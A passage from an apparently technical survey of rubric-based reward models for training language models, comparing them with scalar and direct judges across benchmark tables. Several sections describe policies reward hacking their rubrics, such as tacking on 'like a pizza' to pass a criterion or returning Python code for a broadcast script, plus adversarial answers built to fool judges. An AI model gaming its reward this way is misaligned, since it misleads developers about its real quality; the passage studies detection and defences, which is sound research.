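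The researchers then gave the training logs to a detection agent, a language model with tools for sampling answers, running statistics and recording hypotheses. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was and searched for the training step at which it took hold. The table shows the agent's results with Qwen3.5-plus as the model.

| Dataset and planted feature | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Agent's name for the fault |
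|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | Meta-commentary framing |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | Verbosity and "empower" spam |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | Format template |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | Length inflation |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | Meta-commentary padding |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Self-praise framing |

Its errors total 120 steps, most of them from the format run, where the shortcut spread gradually and the thresholds placed its onset anywhere between steps 301 and 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by a total of 198 steps with the same Qwen model and 274 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 fixed steps, one step at a time, missed three of the six runs.

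The agent was worse at identifying the fault than at finding when it began. On HealthBench, the planted word bias rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". The agent cited that phrase as evidence but called the problem length inflation. A developer relying on that label would add a length penalty and leave the bonus for the phrase in place. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet was less accurate about when the faults began, with a total error of 269 steps, but its descriptions came close to the planted feature in all six runs, which is probably more useful for repairing a reward.

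The experiment doesn't show that criterion scores help, because the agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but no criterion scores. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms, since they scored it only on the six runs that went wrong. The two runs in which the policy ignored the planted feature would have been a natural test of this.

### People as auditors

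No study appears to have compared how well people audit a training reward when given rubric output, free-form critiques or bare scores. The closest is a user study in *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which concerns the evaluation of finished answers. Ten practitioners each used two interfaces. One gave a score and a justification for each criterion. The other, Evalet, also picked out the relevant fragments of the answer, described what each one did and rated it separately. For example, in an explanation of T cells for a young child, it would mark the images of guns and tanks as a problem for age-appropriateness.

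With Evalet, participants found 48% more cases in which the automatic evaluation was inconsistent or disagreed with their own judgment. With the plainer interface, they often gave up on the evaluations and read the answers themselves. Kim and colleagues call the plainer interface's scores "holistic", but it gave one for each criterion, as many rubric-based judges do. The result suggests that criterion scores are hard to check unless they are linked to the passages they are based on. It doesn't show whether criterion scores are easier to check than a single score or a critique.

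Readable criteria can also mislead an auditor, as the generated rubrics misled human evaluators on RubricBench. A fair study would need to count both the faults a rubric helps people find and those it leads them to overlook. CHERRL's planted biases would make such a study fairly easy to run.

### Testing the rubric before training

A developer can also look for faults before any policy has exploited them, for instance by editing answers to see which changes raise the reward. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies general rubrics, which apply to many prompts, and tests them as measuring instruments. Three of its measures matter most here.

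- Agreement is how far three different judge models reach the same results with the rubric, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).
- Stability is the correlation between scores before and after another wording replaces each criterion without changing its meaning.
- The verified fool rate is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. One model writes an answer meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. The attack succeeds if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which doesn't see the score, confirms the violation.

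The table compares rubrics from six methods, averaged over four preference datasets. The last row shows PReMISE's own rubrics after repair.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement | Stability | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 0.54 | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 0.59 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 0.59 | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 0.70 | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 0.37 | 29.7% |
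| PReMISE | 0.53 | 0.60 | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, repaired | 0.52 | 0.61 | 36.0% |

A rubric can be exploited even when the judges using it agree. Judges agreed well when they used Inverse CAI's rubrics, yet more than half of the attacks on those rubrics succeeded. Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate but also the lowest agreement and stability.

To repair a criterion, a model read examples that the judge had wrongly accepted or rejected and proposed edits, such as capping the score or naming something that must not earn credit. The researchers kept an edit only if, on separate data, it lowered the fool rate without reducing agreement. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs went from 65.0% to 64.9%, so a preference benchmark would not have shown the improvement.

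The exact fool rates are uncertain because when the verifying model flagged a violation, a majority of human annotators agreed with it only 73% of the time. Roy and colleagues also did not train a policy on the repaired rubrics, so it is unknown whether the lower rate would hold over thousands of training steps. Still, the direction of the edits matches that of human revisions. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than generated ones, apparently because the revisers mostly corrected vague or lenient criteria.

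### Adding a veto

Some defences against reward hacking rewrite or add criteria, so *RubricArmor* (2026) is too sweeping when it criticises existing defences for leaving faulty criteria in place. In Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, the researchers inspected answers with suspiciously high rewards from early training runs, sorted the tricks they found into types, and wrote a "defence rubric" against them for later runs. Their system, Rubicon, can also give some criteria a veto, so that failing one cancels the reward from all the others.

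Suppose a policy learns to end every Moon answer with "like a pizza", which passes the criterion about a familiar comparison without explaining anything. A developer adds a criterion, with weight 1.0, that the comparison must help to explain the phases. An answer that meets the three old criteria but fails the new one scores 2.7 out of 3.7, or 0.73, under the usual weighted average, and zero if the new criterion acts as a veto.

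Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no numbers for this effect. The finished model beat its base model by an average of 5.2 points over seven tests. That gain reflects the whole training method, so it is weak evidence of the defence rubric's effect.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative test by repairing the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1 and decides whether the policy has met any criterion by a trick. If so, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one with a veto. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The new criterion required a broadcast script.

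The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed. The FollowBench scores here are the stricter version, in which an answer must meet all of a prompt's constraints.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric and two general criteria against hacking | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Repairs without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
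| Repairs without a veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Repairs with both | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

The veto added between one and about two points on each test, but detecting hacking reliably mattered more. Human checkers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about hacking when it had a reference answer, and with 67.1% when it did not. A veto enforces a criterion just as strictly even when it is mistaken, and without the reference, the repaired rubric produced a worse policy than the original on InfoBench and FollowBench.

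Repairs tailored to each prompt also did little better than two general criteria written in advance, except on Arena-Hard. Much of full CARE's advantage comes from what the judge does when it finds no trick. It then looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns that into a sharper criterion. Li and colleagues therefore show that a policy can benefit from an editable rubric, though their method finds faults by comparing answers rather than from changes in the criterion scores.

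### Sending a criterion to a program

Some criteria don't need a language model's judgment. A program can count the words in a Moon answer, and a confident tone won't change the count. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions about images in a method called RLR³. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge scores the remaining criteria.

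The researchers tested the reward on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 that they had constructed to earn undeserved credit.

| Measure | With program | Without program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Undeserved credit, no final answer given | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Undeserved credit, plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Undeserved credit, deliberate attack | 18.0% | 21.2% |

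The program reduced undeserved credit by about a fifth but did not improve accuracy on ordinary answers, where the fault did not show. Deliberate attacks still succeeded often, including 21.4% of the time on the checkable criteria. The weak point is probably the extraction, since a language model can still pull out a value that the answer never gave as its conclusion. A word count avoids this problem because the program reads the answer directly.

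Policies trained with RLR³ scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy with the same rubrics but without the program, so the gain could come from the extra criteria or from a rule that cancels the reward when an answer fails an essential criterion.

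## Policies trained with different complete reward models

Most papers that introduce a rubric-based reward model test it by training the same initial policy with several different reward models. In these tests, policies trained with the best rubric-based models score a few points higher than those trained with a good scalar model, while policies trained with weaker rubric-based models match the scalar-trained policies or score below them. The tests include almost no direct generative judges. The reward models also differ in much more than their use of a rubric, so the tests can show which reward model is good but not why.

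### The RightDiff comparison

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on preferences from several sources. They averaged three scores: the win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

| Source of preferences | Written criteria | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
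|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Prompted AI judge | No | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 | 37.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI ratings) | No | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM | Fixed objectives | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
| Checklist feedback (RLCF) | Yes | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Skywork (scalar) | No | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 47.1 |
| Rubric-RM | Yes | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 47.1 |
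| RightDiff-4B | Yes | 53.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| RightDiff-8B | Yes | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), for reference | – | 50.0 | 22.1 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Skywork, a scalar model, ties with Rubric-RM and the smaller RightDiff. It beats checklist feedback, which scores answers against a list of requirements, by 4.5 points. Skywork and ArmoRM, neither of which writes a rubric, differ by 4.9 points, about three times RightDiff-8B's lead over Skywork.

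That lead of 1.6 points could be due to chance. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and AlpacaEval has 805, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points. Comparing policies on the same prompts cancels some of this error, but the table doesn't include error margins or results from repeated training runs.

The table includes only one direct generative judge, a prompted one that Chen and colleagues describe as GPT-4o scoring each answer separately. The policy trained with this judge performed worse than the policy before training. The table omits the trained judges JudgeLRM, FARE and RM-R1, which the same researchers tested on preference benchmarks. It therefore can't show whether a rubric-based model trains better policies than a trained direct judge.

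The researchers also argue that RightDiff resists rewarding length, whereas the baselines' win rates often drop once length is controlled. But controlling for length also lowers the RightDiff-8B policy's win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the Skywork policy and 5.7 for the Rubric-RM policy. This reduces the RightDiff-8B policy's gain over the untrained policy from 13.6 points to 6.3.

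### Reused and missing results

Only the two RightDiff rows in the table are new. The numbers in all the other rows exactly match a table by Liu and colleagues, though Chen and colleagues do not mention this. Liu and colleagues took their baselines from Viswanathan and colleagues, who introduced checklist feedback. The table therefore combines training runs and evaluations by three teams, although Chen and colleagues used the DPO settings from the checklist work.

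Small differences in how teams run an evaluation can affect scores as much as the choice of reward model. When Liu and colleagues re-evaluated two existing policies on InfoBench without retraining them, the untrained policy's score fell from 78.1 to 76.0 and the checklist-trained policy's fell from 84.1 to 81.5. Both drops are larger than RightDiff-8B's lead over Skywork.

The RightDiff table omits one column of the original table, the style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard, which adjusts for formatting as well as length. Rubric-RM scores 53.1 in that column and Skywork 50.3. With that column included, Rubric-RM averages 48.6 and Skywork 47.9, so their tie in the RightDiff table depends on leaving it out.

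Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW are also absent, though both appear in the same paper's benchmark table. Their published DPO results average 49.1 and 49.4 on the three scores, slightly above RightDiff-8B, but RightDiff beat them by 7 to 9 points on the preference benchmarks.

### Three related models under DPO

The papers on Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW are not independent replications. All seven Rubric-RM authors also worked on the Rubric-ARM paper, and four of them worked on the RUBRIC-ARROW paper. The three papers share an untrained policy and most of their baseline scores.

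The next table gives their results after one round of DPO. The column for non-rubric models shows the best score on each test among policies trained with Skywork, ArmoRM, UltraFeedback or the prompted judge, so it is a demanding standard.

| Test | Untrained | Best non-rubric | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM | RUBRIC-ARROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| InfoBench | 78.1 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
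| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 52.9 | 57.8 | 53.5 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 54.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 49.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 45.7 |

The rubric-based models have their clearest advantage on IFEval and style-controlled Arena-Hard. On IFEval, every non-rubric reward source made the policy worse at following checkable instructions, while all three rubric-based models improved it. They have no such advantage on InfoBench, which also tests instruction following. There, ArmoRM's policy beats Rubric-RM's and practically ties with those of the other two rubric-based models. Rubric-RM and RUBRIC-ARROW also trail Skywork on ordinary Arena-Hard.

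The IFEval gain may come as much from the training data as from the rubrics. Liu and colleagues included instruction-following pairs in which the better answer had passed every automatic check, and IFEval uses the same kind of checks. A direct judge trained on those pairs might well produce a similar gain.

Their medical experiment has a similar weakness. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 21.6, and DPO raised it to 22.5 with ArmoRM, 22.7 with RM-R1 and 23.8 with Rubric-RM. For this test, the researchers fine-tuned Rubric-RM on science and medical data. They used two existing reward models, one of them a Skywork model, to choose the better and worse answers in much of that data, so Rubric-RM learned partly from a scalar model's preferences. The competing reward models had no special preparation for this domain.

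On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, training with Rubric-RM raised the policy's score from 48.7 to 53.6, compared with 50.5 for checklist feedback. The comparison does not include Skywork or ArmoRM. Policies trained with Rubric-ARM (53.7) and RUBRIC-ARROW (53.6) scored about the same as the Rubric-RM policy, although both reward models had higher preference accuracy than Rubric-RM on the ten subsets that the three papers share.

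Xu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which the updated policy writes new answers, the reward model labels them, and training repeats. The average of the four Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores rose from 51.7 to 53.4 with Rubric-ARM, from 50.7 to 53.0 with RUBRIC-ARROW and from 48.6 to 51.3 with Rubric-RM. Skywork's average was 47.9 after only one round, so comparing it with Rubric-ARM's 53.4 would credit the rubric with the benefit of extra training.

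More rounds did not improve every score. RUBRIC-ARROW fell from 80.7 to 80.3 on IFEval and from 37.4 to 36.7 on IFBench. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their model trains the best policies, but their comparison omits Rubric-ARM, whose published average on the four scores is higher both after one round and after several.

### The same models under GRPO

To turn Rubric-ARM's pairwise verdicts into scores for GRPO, Xu and colleagues use a reference answer, which the policy writes by choosing the most probable word at every step. The policy then samples more answers, and the judge compares each one with the reference twice, swapping their order. The reward is

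$$R(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{1}[y \text{ wins when shown first}] + \mathbb{1}[y \text{ wins when shown second}]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If answer A to the Moon prompt is the reference and B beats it only when shown first, B earns 0.5. This scale has just three steps, so ties are likely.

That experiment compared Rubric-ARM with only one other reward model, RM-R1. The policy's average score across IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval was 46.8 before training, 52.3 after training with RM-R1 and 55.4 after training with Rubric-ARM. The largest gap was on IFBench, where the policy scored 30.6 with RM-R1 and 34.8 with Rubric-ARM. RM-R1 writes its own criteria on chat prompts, so this is closer to a comparison of two ways of using criteria than a test of rubrics against direct judgment.

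Rubric-ARM is also less sensitive to the order of the answers. Over six benchmark subsets, changing the order shifted its accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 4.6 and 6.2 for two 7B versions of RM-R1. Xu and colleagues attribute this stability largely to shuffling the answers during judge training. A judge that often changes its preference when the order changes will give many rewards of 0.5, so some of Rubric-ARM's lead may come from the shuffling.

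Jiang and colleagues added Skywork and RIFL, another rubric-based method. The table combines results from the two papers. The average weights IFEval and AlpacaEval equally, and the Rubric-ARM average was recalculated to match.

| Reward model for GRPO | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RIFL | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
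| Skywork | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 | 63.2 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 81.0 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 65.7 |

The policy trained with RUBRIC-ARROW scores 2.4 points higher on average than the one trained with Skywork, mostly because of IFEval and length-controlled AlpacaEval. On ordinary AlpacaEval, the two are nearly level and the RM-R1 policy beats both. The Rubric-ARM policy has the highest win rate on ordinary AlpacaEval but falls just behind the Skywork policy with length control.

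On the same two tests, RUBRIC-ARROW led Skywork by more than four points under DPO. According to the argument about ties, rubrics should help GRPO more than DPO, but this comparison is a poor test of that prediction because a scalar model like Skywork produces finely graded scores and rarely gives ties, unlike a judge that gives marks out of ten.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a best-of-N test on 100 WildBench prompts. The quality of the answers selected by Skywork and Rubric-RM began to decline once there were more than eight candidates, while RUBRIC-ARROW's selections stayed close to the best available answer. Using a rubric was evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation. A language model measured quality by scoring the answers against the benchmark's rubric, a method that might favour a reward model that works in the same way.

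### What changes along with the rubric

A developer choosing between finished reward models can use these results directly. The results are much less useful for isolating the effect of written criteria, because the models also differ in many other ways.

| Reward model | Base model | Main training material | Judging format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Llama 3, 8B | Ratings on 19 objectives | Scores each answer |
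| Skywork (GRPO run) | Llama 3.1, 8B | Preference pairs | Scores each answer |
| Rubric-RM | Two copies of Qwen3-8B | Rubrics and judgments from GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Compares two answers |
| Rubric-ARM | Two copies of Qwen3-8B | Synthetic rubrics and judgments, then preference pairs | Compares two answers |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | Two copies of Qwen3-8B | OpenRubrics rubrics and GPT-5-mini verdicts, then preference pairs | Scores each answer |
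| RightDiff-8B | One copy of Qwen3-8B | Evaluations by Qwen3.5-397B, then preference pairs with reference evidence | Compares two answers |

Model size alone can account for a gap as large as some of those above. The 8B version of RightDiff trained a policy 1.6 points better than the 4B version, equal to its lead over Skywork. The rubric-based models were also trained on outputs from stronger language models, and none of these experiments includes a direct judge trained on outputs from the same models.

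The rubric-based systems may also benefit from their base models. The policy and all the rubric-based judges are Qwen models, whereas ArmoRM and the Skywork model in the GRPO run are built on Llama, and a mismatch between the base models of the policy and the reward model can hurt training. A scalar model built on Qwen3-8B would make the comparison fairer.

The judging format affects the choice of training pairs. For DPO, Rubric-ARM compares two sampled answers and keeps the pair only if the same answer wins in both presentation orders. RUBRIC-ARROW scores several candidates and pairs the highest with the lowest, which should produce clearer contrasts. This difference comes from using pairwise or pointwise judging, so it would exist without any rubric.

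The training settings also differed. Liu and colleagues used a DPO learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, while the two later papers used $8 \times 10^{-7}$. The training objective also had a term for imitating example answers, whose weight rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3. For GRPO, Xu and colleagues used a batch size of 288 and Jiang and colleagues used 64, yet the RM-R1 results in the two papers are identical. These differences in settings could explain at least some of the improvement from one rubric-based model to the next.

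RUBRIC-ARROW provides the clearest evidence that having a rubric matters less than how well the model has learned to use it. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote criteria and judged answers against them, but the DPO policy trained with it averaged 47.4 on the four Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores, just below the policies trained with RIFL (47.5) and Skywork (47.9). Reinforcement learning on the same generator and judge raised the RUBRIC-ARROW policy's average to 50.7.

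### Exchanging only the rubric generator

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these problems in *Rubric Armor* by keeping the judge fixed and changing only the source of the rubric. Their own method, RubricArmor, looks for loopholes in the rubric before training begins. A language model writes a rubric, and an attacker model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion while doing the task badly. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the answer's fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

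The researchers generated rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts with this method and four others, then trained three policies with GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini checked every criterion, all criteria had equal weight, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies. "Direct" in the table means a rubric generated from a single plain prompt, not direct judgment. TICK and RocketEval produce checklists, and ChasingTail refines criteria until they distinguish between good answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

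| Source of rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Direct | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| TICK | 28.3 | 29.2 | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| RocketEval | 36.2 | 32.4 | 54.8 | 55.2 |
| ChasingTail | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

ChasingTail narrowly leads on both ordinary win rates but falls to third, behind RubricArmor and RocketEval, when length and style are controlled. With length control, its AlpacaEval gain shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0. On another policy, Qwen3-4B, RocketEval gains 5.0 points on ordinary AlpacaEval, almost as much as RubricArmor, but only 0.6 with length control, the smallest gain of the five methods.

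RubricArmor leads in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure, including all those that control for length or style. Yang and colleagues also tested the policies on difficult HealthBench conversations, using criteria written by physicians. The Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with RubricArmor averaged 32.2, compared with 30.8 for RocketEval and 28.9 before training. This is decent evidence that better rubrics train better policies when the judge stays the same. But every trained policy learned from a rubric, so the experiment doesn't test whether rubrics beat direct judgment. A rubric reward can also fail to help, as with TICK, whose Arena-Hard scores were slightly below those of the untrained policy.

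The model's scores before policy training are another reason not to mix results from different papers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 53.5 on style-controlled Arena-Hard in this experiment and 42.8 in the OpenRubrics comparison. This 10.7-point gap is larger than the difference any reward model made on that measure in this experiment.

Yang and colleagues also paired the rubric generators from Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Average accuracy on nine preference test sets was 68.0%, 68.5% and 63.9%, respectively, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a plain prompt to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers did not train policies with these three generators. The lower accuracy is partly due to test sets that include mathematics, code and safety, but it also suggests that the complete models succeed partly because their judges had learned to work with their particular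 rubrics.

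## Policies trained by one judge with and without a rubric

A cleaner test of rubrics keeps the judge, the starting policy and the training recipe the same, and changes only whether the judge has written criteria. Five papers report such a test or a close variant. Policies trained with criteria usually score higher, by margins ranging from less than one point to twelve points. In medicine and science, showing the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric removes most of the difference.

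That last result matters because a rubric can help in two ways. Its structure can make the judge check an answer point by point. It can also supply information the judge lacked, if a stronger model wrote the rubric or the writer had a reference answer. Anyone who already has good reference answers could get the second benefit by showing them to the judge.

### A checklist written by the judge

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both to write the criteria and to judge responses against them. The method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), starts from 130,000 real user requests. Four smaller models answer each request, and the teacher lists the ways such answers could fail, as yes-or-no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. In early runs,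 policies sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist asking for a direct, relevant response in a fitting tone.

The training then works as follows.

1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The teacher scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average.
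3. If a program can check the item exactly, the teacher writes one. The program's result, 0 or 100, is averaged with the teacher's score.
4. A weighted average of the item scores decides which answer is better.
5. DPO trains the policy on the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on any single item.

On the Moon prompt, a program would give answer B a score of 0 for the word limit. If the teacher had leniently given B 60, its score on that item would be 30.

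In the matched arm, the same teacher gives each answer 25 overall scores from 0 to 100, using almost the same instructions but no checklist. Another arm uses the UltraFeedback method, in which the teacher rates four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) from 1 to 5. Two more arms use scalar scores, one from ArmoRM and the other from a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. The FollowBench column gives the average share of a prompt's constraints that the policy met.

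| Source of preferences | IFEval | InfoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Teacher, no criteria | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Teacher, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Teacher, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
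| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |

The policy trained with the checklist scores 2.9 to 8.0 points higher in every column than the one trained with the same teacher but no criteria. Part of the reason is that the teacher's preferences were poor without criteria, and training on them made the policy worse on all six measures. The checklist also leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers, so its advantage isn't limited to tests that mark answers against a list, such as InfoBench and FollowBench.

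The paper's title overstates the result, though. The checklist policy scores higher than the Skywork policy on the three instruction-following tests, but lower on Arena-Hard and 8.6 points lower on AlpacaEval. Their averages over the five benchmarks, using ordinary win rates, are nearly equal (67.6 and 67.5).

One example suggests why the teacher did badly without a checklist. A user asks for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without the checklist, the teacher gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of text in several languages, but with it, the scores were 95.2 and 0. The program that was supposed to check for Spanish passed both. The argument about resolution predicts ties like this, although the researchers chose the example and don't report how common such ties were.

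Besides the checklist, the checklist arm differs from the other arm in three ways. It has programs, a wide gap on one item can decide whether a pair is kept, and it uses many more judgments per answer. The programs don't seem to explain the result. On the stricter version of FollowBench, which requires an answer to meet every constraint, the checklist policy scored 75.3 with programs and 73.8 without them, against 70.3 for the teacher without criteria. Averaging away noise is also an unlikely explanation, because cutting the scores per item from 25 to 5 hardly changed the results on IFEval and InfoBench. Nobody tested the selection of pairs separately.

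Viswanathan and colleagues also tried checklists that the teacher wrote from the prompt alone. The teacher could have worked out everything in these checklists while scoring, so any gain has to come from their structure. On InfoBench the gain was as large as before, with a score of 84.3 against 76.1 without criteria. On FollowBench the policy scored 82.5, only a point above the result without criteria. On IFEval its four component scores average 75.8 (the paper prints 76.9), which is below the untrained policy. Structure was therefore enough on InfoBench, but the other two benchmarks required criteria based on how actual answers go wrong.

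### How much comes from the reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the rubrics bring in outside information because GPT-4o (for medicine) and o3-mini (for science) wrote them from reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge applied the rubrics with either explicit or implicit aggregation. In the two baselines without a rubric, the judge gave a score from 1 to 10, either without the reference answer (Direct-Likert) or with it (Reference-Likert).

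Implicit aggregation did best overall. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric variant beat Direct-Likert by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. The gains over Reference-Likert were small but consistent. The researchers found explicit aggregation easier to interpret but brittle, because its weights are hard to set by hand.

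A second experiment separates the two benefits better. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. They used implicit aggregation for all the rubrics.

| What the judge sees besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
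| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Of the 12.0-point gain with the rubric, 7.8 points come from the reference answer alone. Compared with a judge given the same reference answer, the rubric adds 4.2 points. The weakest rubric variant beats Reference-Likert by only 0.3 points, which is too small to be meaningful on 1,000 prompts, although Gunjal and colleagues write that it "significantly surpasses" Reference-Likert.

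Using a rubric without a reference answer gained 8.1 points over the judge given neither. That gain could still come from a stronger model's knowledge, since o3-mini wrote the rubrics and reasons better than the judge. The researchers therefore had other models write rubrics without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2, those by GPT-4o-mini, the judge's own model, to 32.7, and those by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model, to 31.9. If a weak model's rubrics add about eight points, superior knowledge can't explain most of the gain.

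The list may have helped mainly because of how the test is graded. GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, graded each HealthBench answer against physicians' criteria. A policy that learns to cover many separate points will score well this way whether or not its answers are better for patients. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because each multiple-choice question has one correct option, but it is much smaller.

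The size of the gain also varied with the judge. In another set of medical runs, the researchers used four judges to train policies, with and without a rubric.

| Judge | With rubric | Without rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained the most from the rubric, as one would expect if a rubric compensates for a judge's weaknesses. But the 14B judge gained almost nothing, so the gain doesn't change steadily with size.

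Changing the details of the rubric had fairly little effect. The policy scored 34.9 on HealthBench when trained with only the essential criteria, and 37.2 with all of them. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the full rubric scored 37.2 in this comparison and 35.9 in the earlier one, with what looks like the same setup.

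### One general list for every prompt

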